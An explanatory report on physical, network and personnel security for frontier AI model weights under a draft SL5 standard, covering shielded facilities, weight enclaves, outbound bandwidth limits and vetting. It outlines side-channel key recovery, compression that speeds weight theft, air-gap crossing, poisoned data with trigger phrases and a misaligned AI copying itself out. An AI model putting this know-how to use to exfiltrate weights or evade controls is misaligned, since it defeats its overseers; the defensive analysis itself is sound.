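Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules to a private company. Model weights and other protected secrets take the place of classified information, and the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility. Their draft requires any system that can reach protected information over the network to be in a Red Zone, built to ICD 705 standards. A Black Zone, which has no network path to that information, can be in the same building.

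A researcher in San Francisco whose computer connects to the protected network in Texas also has to work in a Red Zone, so the construction rules apply well beyond the data hall. All equipment in a Red Zone must use cables. That rules out wireless headsets and keyboards in an office, and also wireless temperature sensors and maintenance crews' tablets in a data hall.

The draft adds a second barrier around the most sensitive machines, those that process protected models inside a Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network with direct access to the weights. These machines must be in shielded racks that meet National Security Agency specification NSA 94-106.

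Cables that carry traffic from a Weight Enclave out of a Red Zone need a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with tamper alarms. Government agencies normally use such conduit to carry unencrypted secrets through less secure space, but the draft requires it even for encrypted traffic between buildings. A likely reason is that a spy with access to the cable could record the encrypted traffic and try to steal the key later, or a saboteur could cut the cable.

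The draft is inconsistent about which connections need alarmed conduit. Its overview requires conduit for nearby connections, but its chapter on facilities requires it for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone. The narrower requirement is presumably what was meant, because laying alarmed conduit between distant sites would be impractical.

### How a faint emission could expose a whole model

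In a data centre that holds model weights, TEMPEST rules matter because they protect the encryption keys, which could leak out as stray radio signals. The weights themselves are far too large to leak this way.

1. A chip uses a key to encrypt or decrypt data. As its circuits switch, its power draw and electromagnetic field change slightly, in a pattern that depends partly on the key.
2. The attacker records those changes with an antenna, a probe near the chip or a device on the power line.
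3. One recording is mostly noise, so the attacker collects many that use the same key and averages them. Averaging 10,000 recordings reduces random noise by a factor of 100.
4. The attacker works out the key one byte at a time, by testing which of the 256 possible values best fits the recordings. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, so this takes 32 × 256 = 8,192 tests. Guessing the whole key at once could take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts.
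5. The attacker uses the key to open an encrypted copy of the weights.

The difference in size is enormous. A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 256 = 62.5 billion

If an emission leaked one useful bit per second, the attacker would have the key in 256 seconds but would need about 507,000 years to get the weights. To leak the weights in 30 days, the emission would have to carry about 6 million useful bits per second without interruption.

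The key is useless without the encrypted file, so the attacker must also steal a backup, remove a disk or record data from a cable. An OC5 operation has the staff to pursue the key and the file at the same time. There is still dispute over how feasible the measurement is against modern accelerators. An operator can make the measurement harder by changing keys often, so that the attacker gets fewer measurements of each key.

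Small secrets other than keys are also at risk. A page of research notes on a screen is only a few thousand bytes.

### Foil in the wall and a fully shielded room

Many SCIFs block radio signals only weakly or not at all, though builders often assume otherwise. Under ICD 705, a government specialist called the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority decides whether a room needs shielding, based partly on how much controlled space surrounds it. Rooms that need shielding usually get a layer of metal foil inside the walls.

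*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an engineering guide from In Compliance, warns builders not to treat the foil method as interchangeable with NSA 94-106. The NSA specification requires a metal enclosure on all six sides, with special doors, filters on electrical lines and treated openings for pipes and air. It calls for as much as 100 decibels of shielding at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz. In the foil method, the foil sits between sheets of plasterboard, and the screws that hold the outer sheet pierce it. The guide also reports that one foil named in the government's specifications provides less than 100 decibels of shielding above 1.5 gigahertz, even in the manufacturer's data.

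A reduction of 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. In open air, power falls with the square of distance, so this much shielding cuts the distance from which a given antenna can read the signal by a factor of 100,000, for example from a kilometre to about a centimetre.

Distance provides some protection, because moving an eavesdropper's antenna from 5 metres to 500 metres away cuts the power it receives by a factor of 10,000, or 40 decibels. A remote campus with a wide fence line therefore needs less shielding against outsiders than a city office, where a rival could rent the floor above. A wide fence line does not protect against a receiver hidden inside it.

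The SL5 draft uses ICD 705 for the room and NSA 94-106 for the racks. This is consistent, but the draft gives no decibel figure for the room's radio shielding, so a contractor could reasonably read the requirement as a layer of foil or a full metal enclosure, at very different prices. The NSA specification is also not publicly available.

### Fitting an AI campus behind these walls

Computing in accredited rooms is not new, and the government now wants to do more of it with AI. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to leading AI labs, will put its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres. Leidos, a defence contractor, will handle accreditation and secure design. The Pentagon has also discussed letting AI companies train models on classified data in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's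 *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. These plans suggest that racks of accelerators are compatible with SCIF rules, but they do not show that the rules work for a frontier training campus, which is larger.

The 100,000-GPU cluster described earlier has about 1,400 racks. At an assumed 130 kilowatts each:

1,400 racks × 130 kilowatts = 182 megawatts

Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and the heat has to leave through the perimeter. If cooling water warms by 10°C on its way through the hall, the flow is:

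182,000 kilowatts ÷ (4.2 × 10) ≈ 4,300 litres per second

At 2 metres per second, that much water needs about 30 supply pipes, each 30 centimetres across, and another 30 return pipes. The specifications call for as few openings as possible and were written for rooms that need a few air ducts and a sprinkler line. Treating about 60 large pipes is possible, since shielding companies already make fittings for plumbing, but each pipe has to keep a tight electrical bond with the shield despite vibration and temperature changes.

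Power raises a similar problem. The draft calls for dedicated power conditioning so that nobody can learn secrets from fluctuations on the supply line. But a campus often feeds several halls from one substation, some of which may belong to other companies, and filters sized for an office circuit cannot handle 182 megawatts. The combined load of 100,000 chips probably masks the tiny variations caused by a key in one of them, though someone watching the substation might see when a training run starts and stops. A probe on the supply to a single rack is a more serious threat, so conditioning the power close to the racks makes more sense than filtering the whole site.

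Repairs may be the hardest part to reconcile with the rules. If 5% of the GPUs need replacing each year, staff have to change about 14 a day:

100,000 × 0.05 ÷ 365 ≈ 14

Every hardware replacement involves bringing new equipment in through a vestibule and taking old equipment out, and a shielded rack loses its shielding while its door is open. A large cluster needs plumbers, electricians and suppliers' engineers almost constantly, whereas a classified office might admit an outside repair crew a few times a month. The operator will have to either hire its own staff for this work or employ permanent escorts.

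### Cost, time and the price of waiting

The published figures on cost come from offices and laboratories, and they are vague. Fisher puts an ICD 705 space at several times the price of ordinary office space. A rough calculation shows how that might scale. Suppose each rack needs 5 square metres including aisles, an ordinary office fit-out costs $2,000 per square metre, and "several times" means five:

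1,400 × 5 × $2,000 × 5 = $70 million

If 100,000 idle GPUs cost $4.8 million a day, as in the earlier example, $70 million equals about 15 days of lost computing. The estimate leaves out full shielding, power filters and guards, any of which could raise it a great deal. But even at three times the price, the secure room would cost less than a two-month delay, so time is probably a bigger obstacle for a frontier lab than construction cost.

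Cushman & Wakefield estimate that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record complaints from industry representatives that accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months. Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* reported that the Pentagon announced about 50 mobile SCIFs in September 2026, partly because fixed ones require so much time and money from smaller suppliers. A lab that approves its own facility would avoid the government's queue, but it would still have to wait for vault doors, shielding and skilled installers.

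The rules are also changing. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence told owners of existing SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Cushman & Wakefield report that a memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew the requirement for compliance plans, leaving contractors without a single government-wide date, though Fisher still gave the 2028 deadline in July 2026. Holland & Knight's *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025) described a new ICD 705 that required radio shielding in every SCIF and would force many owners to rebuild. Version 1.5.1 leaves shielding to the specialist's judgement, but the next version may well be stricter. Industry representatives told the same advisory committee in March 2026 that a new TEMPEST assessment tool tended to rate every scenario high risk. A lab designing a hall now can build to version 1.5.1 but should leave room for more shielding.

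Adding protection later is much worse than building it in. Shielding goes behind the finished surface of a wall, so installers have to strip the wall first. Holland & Knight warn that retrofitting can cost more than rebuilding, and that tenants cannot stay in the space during the work. A cluster would have to stop or move. Ninety days of idle GPUs would cost:

90 × $4.8 million = $432 million

That is about six times the estimate for building the secure room from the start. It would also bring construction crews into a hall that already holds the weights.

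A lab that hasn't yet committed to SL5 can make a later switch easier. During construction, it can run the walls from slab to slab, leave space for vestibules, separate the power feeds, fit pipe sleeves that can take shielding and lay conduit between buildings. The specifications allow spare conduit through a SCIF wall if the builder fills it with sound-absorbing material and caps the end. The lab can install locks, alarm sensors and some shielded enclosures later. Preparing the building this way is the only realistic way to meet the SL5 Task Force's goal of activating SL5 within six months, since six months is too short to rebuild a hall.

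### What to shield and which rules to keep

An operator can put the main shield around each rack, around the hall or around the entire building.

| Shield around | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each rack | Also protects against a technician or hidden receiver inside the hall | About 2,800 coolant connections for 1,400 racks, and a break in the shield at each repair |
| The hall | About 60 large pipes to treat; staff can open racks without breaking the shield | No protection from anyone already inside |
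| The building | Covers offices and storage as well | The largest surface, with the most doors, loading bays and visitors |

Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding around the Red Zone and shielded racks for the machines that process protected models. Against a state that has recruited a technician, the rack is the barrier that matters. ETS-Lindgren sells shielded enclosures built to NSA 94-106 that can hold a standard 42-unit rack or something larger. Removing 130 kilowatts of heat from such an enclosure is harder than fitting the rack inside.

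Shielding only the few machines that handle keys would be far cheaper. But another part of the draft would keep data encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, to hide the weights from the host computer. Every accelerator would then have to use a key, so the number of places where a key might leak would rise from a handful to 100,000. Short-lived keys and chips that give off less information would reduce the danger with less metal shielding, but chip makers would have to build those chips.

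The draft also leaves open which parts of ICD 705 a company should apply. That depends on whether the company fears only theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, misbehaving AI systems and theft of research ideas. To prevent theft of weights and keys, the machine hall needs strong doors, alarms, protected cables and shielding. Sound ratings matter little there, because overhearing speech would not give a thief the model. The government's specifications relax the sound requirements for areas where nobody discusses secrets, which would likely include a hall full of pumps and fans.

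Research offices need nearly the opposite protections from the data hall. They hold no accelerators, but people talk and draw on whiteboards all day, so sound ratings, covered windows and a ban on personal phones are the priority. These rooms resemble the SCIFs that builders already know, so published SCIF costs and construction times apply fairly directly. If a lab can afford only part of the programme, its offices are the easier place to start, although securing them doesn't protect the model weights in the data hall.

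ICD 705 helps least against sabotage. Its specifications aim to stop people from seeing, hearing or carrying off secrets, and to detect unauthorised entry. Pumps, transformers and cooling towers contain no secrets and usually stand outside the walls, but an attacker who wrecks them can stop a training run without entering a Red Zone. A lab that fears sabotage as much as theft has to write its own rules for guarding that equipment.

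## Separating networks and limiting what can leave

Physical barriers don't stop an attacker who gets in over the network, so the SL5 draft also includes network rules. These rules are designed for the possibility that an attacker will someday run malicious software right beside the weights. They are meant to make copying the weights out so slow that the theft fails even if nobody notices it.

### An isolated network with a stricter one inside

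Thiergart and colleagues begin with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Staff use it to train protected models, do research on them and run them for internal work. The network can cover several sites, including remote offices.

This network contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold all machines that have to read the weights directly. These include machines that train, run or fine-tune the model (train it further for a narrower purpose), and those used for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers do. Other systems, including less sensitive models, stay outside. Each enclave occupies a single site, and a company with several enclaves may not connect them directly.

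The draft describes an enclave as air-gapped too, which stretches the word, because researchers outside still send it code and questions and get answers back through a narrow, controlled connection. OpenAI complained in 2024 that "airgap" was an underspecified term, and that complaint applies here. The draft also does not specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

The two layers let a lab apply its slowest and most annoying rules to as few machines as possible. If researchers had to follow enclave rules for every small experiment, they would look for ways around them.

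Links between sites run through cables that the company doesn't control, so the draft requires two encryption devices in a row at each end of a link, made by different manufacturers. The second device encrypts the traffic again, so a spy who finds a flaw in one product still has to break the other. This "Rule of Two" comes from a National Security Agency programme for protecting classified information with commercial products. Two brands can still contain the same chip or software library, so a careful buyer would also ask about components.

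The extra devices also make the link less reliable. Traffic from one site to another passes through four of them. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently:

0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996

The link would be down for about 35 hours a year. For security, a broken encryptor should block traffic rather than let it through unencrypted, but the draft does not yet specify how to provide backups for devices that fail this way.

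### Approved code only

Only software that the company has tested, approved and signed can run in a Weight Enclave. A digital signature is a value computed from a file with a private key, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. The accelerators must themselves check the signatures on their firmware and on the small programs that perform each mathematical operation. The draft also bans interactive coding in an enclave, so a researcher cannot open a session there and try out commands.

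A valid signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the program is safe. Thiergart and colleagues are particularly worried about composition attacks, in which an intruder who controls the host computer runs approved operations in an order that nobody approved. For example, one operation might copy a block of numbers and another might format numbers as output. Each is necessary and harmless on its own, but together they could send out the weights.

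The draft suggests two defences. Firmware on the accelerator could check that operations run in an approved sequence, or developers could fuse many operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing. The draft leaves open whether either would be practical for the work labs need to do.

Review also takes a lot of labour. Suppose 200 researchers each submit three programs a week for use in the enclave, and each program takes two hours to check:

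200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 hours a week

That is full-time work for 30 skilled reviewers. Handing the job to AI models will be tempting but risky because, according to the draft, attackers may write code specifically to fool an AI reviewer.

The rules are looser outside the enclaves, where researchers and AI models can run new code without full human review as long as it runs in a confined machine with few privileges. This matters for a lab automating its research, because a protected model can design hundreds of experiments a day and run them on machines that have no access to its weights.

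### Screening what comes in

An isolated network still needs fresh data and software, and either could carry an attack. For instance, someone could plant training examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. Under the draft, all outside data first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens the data there and quarantines anything suspicious, and people then review all or a sample of the quarantined material. The rule covers images, audio, code and configuration files as well as text. The company also records which version of the screening software checked each file, so it can rescan old files when the software improves.

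This screening is the weakest part of the layout because, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, no existing method reliably catches malicious data from a skilled attacker. Human reviewers won't catch what the software misses if they check only the data it flags.

A data diode, which can physically carry data in only one direction, would be a natural way to move approved files inward. It typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre, a sensor at the other, and no fibre going back. A diode after the staging area would stop that connection from carrying secrets out, but it would not stop a poisoned file from coming in. Route Fifty's *Security compliance and collaboration* (2020), an article about government networks, notes that a diode guarantees the direction of travel but cannot inspect the data for malware. Agencies use a separate device, called a guard, for that.

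### One experiment from request to result

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to know whether extra training on a new public collection of mathematics problems would improve a protected model in Texas.

1. The collection arrives in the staging area. Software screens it, a reviewer examines the flagged items, and the accepted problems move onto the isolated network.
2. The researcher writes the training code and tries it on a small, less sensitive model outside the enclave.
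3. The code travels to Texas through two encryptors at each end of the link.
4. Reviewers test the code and the company signs it. Two people must approve the job because it involves protected weights.
5. Inside the enclave, the accelerators check the signatures, load the weights and run the training.
6. The new checkpoint stays in the enclave. Another signed program tests the new model there and reduces the output to scores and a few hundred sample answers.
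7. The summary leaves through the enclave's speed-limited connection and returns to San Francisco.

A 10-megabyte summary takes 80 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second, or about 13 minutes at 100 kilobits per second. For the researcher, either wait is short compared with the several days of code review that come first.

The limit becomes a problem if the scores look odd and the researcher wants to see what happened inside the model. In a model with 100 layers and 16,384 values per layer, stored at two bytes each, a record of one token takes:

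100 × 16,384 × 2 ≈ 3.3 megabytes

A record of 1,000 tokens would take more than seven hours to leave at 1 megabit per second. The researcher would do better to write an analysis program, get it signed and run it in the enclave, even though that means another round of review. Debugging under these rules would be slow, and researchers would probably complain about that more than about anything else in the layout.

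### How fast data may leave

OpenAI's clusters in 2024 restricted where outgoing traffic could go. The SL5 draft also limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, using hardware that cannot exceed a fixed speed. An intruder who controlled every computer inside, or a misaligned AI model trying to copy itself out, would still have to wait for the data to leave at that speed.

The 2-terabyte model from the earlier example contains 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary office connection, it could leave in 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second:

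16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 16 million seconds ≈ 185 days

At 100 kilobits per second, it would take about five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

RAND (2024) reported a heated argument among its experts about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Some of this disagreement may come from picturing different kinds of work. A model with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens needs 17 bits to identify each one. A public service that produces a million tokens a second therefore sends out 17 megabits per second:

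16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 17,000,000 ≈ 941,000 seconds ≈ 11 days

A connection fast enough to serve those customers could transmit the whole model out of the data centre in 11 days. Internal use needs far less bandwidth. A limit of 100 kilobits per second allows about 5,900 tokens a second, enough for more than 1,000 people to read the model's answers continuously.

Automated research, the draft's primary use case, falls between the two. If 10,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second to systems outside the enclave, they need a connection of 8.5 megabits per second, which could transmit the weights in 22 days. The draft suggests several ways to reduce the traffic. The lab can strip out the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. If 90% of the tokens are reasoning, removing them extends the time to about 218 days. The protected model could also send out only a broad plan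 and leave a less capable model to write the code.

The draft does not set a speed limit, so an operator has to choose one based on the size of its models and how long it wants to hold off a thief. The smallest protected model should determine the limit, because it would be the quickest to steal. The number of enclaves also matters, because a thief who has broken into five that hold the same model can take a fifth from each, which cuts the time needed from 185 days to 37.

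Limiting the speed at which data can leave does almost nothing to protect small secrets. Even at 100 kilobits per second, about a gigabyte can leave in a day, which is probably enough for all of a lab's training code. An encryption key could leave in a few thousandths of a second. This is one good reason to treat the protection of research ideas as a separate problem, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do.

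### How compression helps a thief

The times above are for an exact copy of the model, but a thief could compress it first. Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, though only moderately, because the compressed version has to work straight away. A thief could compress the model much further and repair the damage later with some extra training on other machines.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight. They then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train it originally. Its accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6%. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same retraining, so most of the compressed model's ability must have come from its compressed weights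 rather than the retraining.

The paper reports 16-fold to 100-fold compression relative to models stored at 16 bits per weight. The 2-terabyte example already uses 8 bits per weight, so its gain is half as large. At 1.15 bits per weight, it shrinks to about 290 gigabytes. If the 100-fold figure held for a frontier model, the example would shrink to 40 gigabytes.

| Outbound limit | Full model, 2 TB | Compressed to 290 GB | Compressed to 40 GB |
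|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 38 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 27 days | 3.7 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 266 days | 37 days |

The evidence for the 290-gigabyte column is stronger than for the 40-gigabyte one. The repair experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model. The evidence for stronger compression comes largely from measuring how closely compressed weights match the originals in larger models, with up to 70 billion weights. Larger models seemed easier to compress, which would help an attacker, but a close match does not prove that a repaired model would work well.

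A shorter theft is also harder to catch. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have the same chance of noticing the theft each day. If that chance is 1%, a thief at the 1-megabit limit has this chance of finishing undetected with the full model:

0.99¹⁸⁵ ≈ 0.16, or 16%

With the 290-gigabyte version, the chance rises to about 77%.

A cautious operator should therefore base the limit on the model's compressed size. To make a thief wait a year for 290 gigabytes, the limit would have to be about 73 kilobits per second. For 40 gigabytes, it would be about 10 kilobits per second, or 600 tokens a second, which would be restrictive even for internal research. The signed-code rule makes compression harder for a thief, who would first have to get unapproved software to run inside the enclave and then do a lot of computing there to compress a huge model.

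The paper also examines defences built into the model, such as making the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues favour hidden watermarks, which are cheap and can later show where a stolen model came from. These would help against a company that sold a stolen model, but much less against an intelligence service that kept it to itself.

### Air gaps leak

Air-gapped networks sometimes connect to outside networks by accident. Many Secret and Top Secret networks in the United States automatically test whether anything on them can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended connections happened about 300 times a year on such networks, though it is unclear whether this estimate applies to each network or to all of them together. An unintended connection also doesn't mean that anything was stolen. Still, the organisations that own these networks have strict rules and decades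 of practice, and an AI company isolating its first network is unlikely to do better.

Attackers can also cross air gaps deliberately. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET, which found 17 families of malware that had crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, all probably linked to states. Many operated for years before anyone detected them. Almost half used a software flaw to start automatically when someone plugged in the device, and almost half could carry commands in as well as data out. The true number of families is probably higher, since the study covers only those that researchers found.

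Attackers can also trick staff into connecting an outside device to an isolated network, for example by breaking an important service so that staff need to find the fault. RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids such connections even in an emergency, so a company has to accept that a failed training run may stay down longer.

Researchers have sent data across air gaps using ultrasound from a computer's internal speaker and radio waves from its data cables. These methods are too slow to move a model, but they could leak a key.

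The Weight Enclave provides a second barrier here. Suppose someone accidentally connects the wider SL5 network to the internet for a day. An attacker could steal research documents at full speed, but the enclave's limit would still restrict how fast the weights could leave. At 1 megabit per second, 10.8 gigabytes could leave that day, about half of one percent of the full model. With the most extreme compression in the table, the same amount of data would hold about a quarter of the model, so the operator would still need to find the connection quickly.

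Frequent testing is a cheap way to find connections that let data escape. The draft requires companies to test for them but lets each company decide how often. A test every three months would have only about a 1% chance of catching a connection that lasted one day, while automatic hourly tests would almost certainly find it.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

The SL5 layout must accommodate constant changes to models and code, whereas RAND's August 2026 design for running finished models gets much of its security from prohibiting any changes.

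The design divides the data centre into partitions, connects them with data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for exchanges between them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component does what its specification requires for every possible input. Engineers can do this for a small, simple component, but not for a whole modern GPU with all its software. RAND therefore favours purpose-built parts with as few features as possible.

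A request might enter through one diode, pass through a component that accepts only correctly formatted text, and reach the model. The answer would then leave through another diode. No single connection works in both directions, so an outsider cannot log in as on an ordinary server. But a diode controls only the direction of data, not the amount, so the outgoing diode could still carry weights disguised as answers. The site would also need a limit on how much data can leave.

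In March, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer, of RAND, and Young, 2026) presented a very similar set of choices. The site they describe runs fixed software with no networking, has few staff, restricts what people can physically bring in, and requires users to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young argue that adding security controls to general-purpose equipment brings only limited benefits, which amounts to a criticism of most existing standards, including overlays on SP 800-53.

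These restrictions rule out training and daily research. They also rule out ordinary public chatbots, whose users expect instant answers, and AI agents that browse the web. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a surprising choice if users have to tolerate delays, though a site could keep a model available for planning and analysis during a long crisis.

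| | SL5 draft | RAND's inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| New software | Allowed after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Main protection against theft over the network | Hardware limit on outgoing data | Partitions, diodes and verified protocols |
| Hardware | Commercial accelerators with security features that chip makers still have to add | Purpose-built components with few features |
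| Poorly suited to | Serving the public | Training, daily research and serving the public |

RAND recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes because the facility as a whole is unproven, even though the individual technologies may be proven. The SL5 draft is harder to meet because it requires accelerators that no company sells yet.

A lab could use both designs, training a model under the SL5 rules and then carrying the finished weights on encrypted drives to an inference centre for government users. Neither design would let it sell the same model to millions of people. To do that, it would have to accept a faster outgoing connection and rely more on detecting theft.

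### Training one model at several sites

The rules for Weight Enclaves conflict with the way some companies now train their largest models. When two sites train one model together, each works on different data and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results before the next step. For a model with two trillion weights, an update at two bytes per weight is 4 terabytes. If a step takes 30 seconds, each site has to send:

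32,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 30 seconds ≈ 1 terabit per second

That is about a million times the 1-megabit limit, at which one exchange would take 370 days. But a terabit connection could carry out the 2-terabyte model in 16 seconds, so simply exempting training traffic would defeat the limit's purpose.

Thiergart and colleagues require companies to use encrypted physical media to move anything that exceeds the limit. They speculate that companies could carry drives between sites once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Reinforcement learning is a good candidate for this because much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which each site can do alone. Copying 4 terabytes onto fast drives takes about ten minutes, so most of the delay would come from the journey. However, the sites would exchange updates once a day instead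 of nearly 3,000 times, and nobody has shown that a frontier model would learn as well that way.

Some training methods let sites work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With 500 steps of 30 seconds each, the sites would exchange updates about every four hours and need roughly 2 gigabits per second. That is 500 times less than before, but still about 2,000 times the limit.

Daily drives can also carry malware, since staff plug them in from outside to the most sensitive machines in the company. The malware in ESET's study crossed air gaps this way. Encryption protects the data if someone steals a drive during transport, but it does not stop a tampered drive from attacking the computer that reads it. The operator would need to pass every drive through a separate machine that checks it and copies out only the expected data.

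The draft's authors would consider changing the rule if someone showed that encrypted long-distance links could withstand a top intelligence service. Operators could then treat two distant enclaves almost as one, with a fast link between them and a slow connection to everything else. Security staff could also check random samples of the traffic by repeating the calculations behind them. If a thief had to replace 1,000 blocks of training data with stolen weights and the staff checked 1% of all blocks, the chance of missing every one would be:

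0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

This would catch the thief, but only after some of the weights had left. It would also require training calculations to give the same result each time, and on large clusters they often do not.

Until someone solves these problems, the safest choice for a lab that wants SL5 protection is to train each protected model at one site. The lab can use a second site for other models or for running finished ones. Training a model at only one site makes sabotage more damaging, so the second site should also hold a recent checkpoint, delivered on encrypted drives. With weekly deliveries, the lab would lose at most about a week of training if someone destroyed the first site, but it would have one more copy to guard.

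## Limiting which people can reach the weights and the research

The facility has to let in the staff who load the weekly checkpoint onto drives, carry the drives to the second site and plug them in. It also has to admit the people who approve the code that runs in a Weight Enclave and those who replace broken accelerators. Walls and bandwidth limits do little against people who need this access. The operator's remaining options are to keep their number small, vet them carefully and make sure that none of them can act alone.

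### Need-to-know and the two-person rule

Governments set two conditions for access to secrets. Under the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* order, a security clearance means someone is eligible to see classified information, but they also need a work reason to see it, called need-to-know. Compartmentalisation applies the same idea to whole projects. Each project has its own list of members, and being on one list doesn't give someone access to other projects.

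Shortening the list is probably the cheapest protection a lab can buy. Assume that a foreign service has a 0.1% chance of recruiting any given employee in a year. If 2,000 employees can reach the weights, the chance that it recruits at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86%

With 30 people on the list, it falls to 3%.

The next step is to require two people for anything dangerous. Under dual authorisation, a system refuses a command until two authorised people approve it, which stops a lone insider from copying weights at a keyboard. Two-person integrity stops a lone insider from pocketing a disk by requiring two authorised people to stay in a room together, where each can see what the other is doing.

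If a theft needs two recruits, the chance that the same 30 people include both drops to about 0.04%. That figure is too low because it treats the recruitments as independent. A spy who has recruited one employee will ask which colleagues are in debt, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. NIST suggests rotating the pairs of employees to make collusion harder.

In version 0.1 of the SL5 draft, from March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues emphasise dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve operations on protected models and their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, the most heavily vetted kind of employee. The lab must enforce this technically, through approval software or by splitting a key among several holders.

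### The five sensitivity levels

The draft gives every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. A separate framework dated November 2025 defines the levels in detail. Staff at all five levels fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long government questionnaire about an applicant's past, relatives, finances and foreign contacts.

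| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | More intensive | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and references | More intensive again | Also giving notice of travel; acknowledging dual authorisation |
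| SenL-5 | Interviews, as at SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of activity on compartmented systems | Also custodian protocols; restrictions after leaving the company |

The lab rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months, a surprisingly small difference given how much more a custodian could steal. The US government uses fewer grades. *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, in the online federal rulebook (eCFR), sorts national-security posts into three levels by how much damage the holder could do.

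Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the lab logs what they do. In a hall that operates around the clock, with each custodian working about 35 hours a week after leave, that requires:

168 hours × 2 people ÷ 35 hours ≈ 10 custodians

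These ten people only keep the room legally occupied. Escorting plumbers and repair crews takes more.

The rule works badly in research offices. Researchers connected to the protected network also work in Red Zones, so 300 of them in San Francisco would each need SenL-5 status or an escort. At one escort for every ten researchers, 30 custodians would spend their days escorting them. Giving all 300 SenL-5 status would be worse, since it would undo the benefit of a short list. A later version could let SenL-4 staff work unescorted in offices and keep the strict rule for halls that contain a Weight Enclave.

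### Copying a checkpoint to another site

The two-trillion-weight model from earlier has a full checkpoint of 18 terabytes, including the training averages. It would take more than four years to leave through a 1-megabit connection, so the lab has to move it on encrypted drives. A careful procedure could look like this:

1. An engineer files a request that names the checkpoint, the destination and the reason.
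2. Two other people approve it, at least one of them a custodian. The software will not start the copy without both approvals.
3. Two custodians enter the hall at the first site, attach the drives and run a signed program that encrypts the checkpoint as it copies. At 7 gigabytes per second, this takes about 43 minutes.
4. Two couriers carry the sealed drives. They never have the key.
5. Two custodians at the second site inspect the seals, pass the drives through a separate checking machine and load the encrypted file.
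6. Two more people, including a custodian, approve the release of the key. The custodians in the hall confirm that the file matches the original, then wipe the drives.

This takes 11 people if nobody fills two roles. The SL5 draft itself requires the encrypted drives, the dual authorisation and the pairs inside each Red Zone, but it does not explicitly require a different pair at each stage. The same two custodians could therefore approve the copy, make it, carry it and open it, so an attacker who recruited both could steal the model.

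Using separate teams costs little. Allow half an hour for the request and each approval, two hours for each custodian in a hall and eight hours for each courier:

(5 × 0.5) + (4 × 2) + (2 × 8) = 26.5 hours

Weekly deliveries therefore require less work than one full-time job. Having enough trusted people on duty at both sites is harder. The approval step is familiar, since OpenAI's clusters already had one in 2024.

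### What a private employer cannot check

A company can copy the government's questionnaire, but it cannot carry out the same investigation. Government investigators can search intelligence files that no employer may see. Lying to them on the form is a federal crime, while someone who lies to an employer usually risks only losing the job. Since 1988, federal law has also barred most private employers from using lie detectors.

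State law adds further limits. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of monitoring staff in California and Illinois as an open question and name three laws:

- California's ICRAA covers background investigations. An employer generally has to give notice and obtain written consent each time it orders an investigative report, which makes continuous checking awkward.
- California's CPRA gives employees rights over the personal data their employer collects, including the right to see it.
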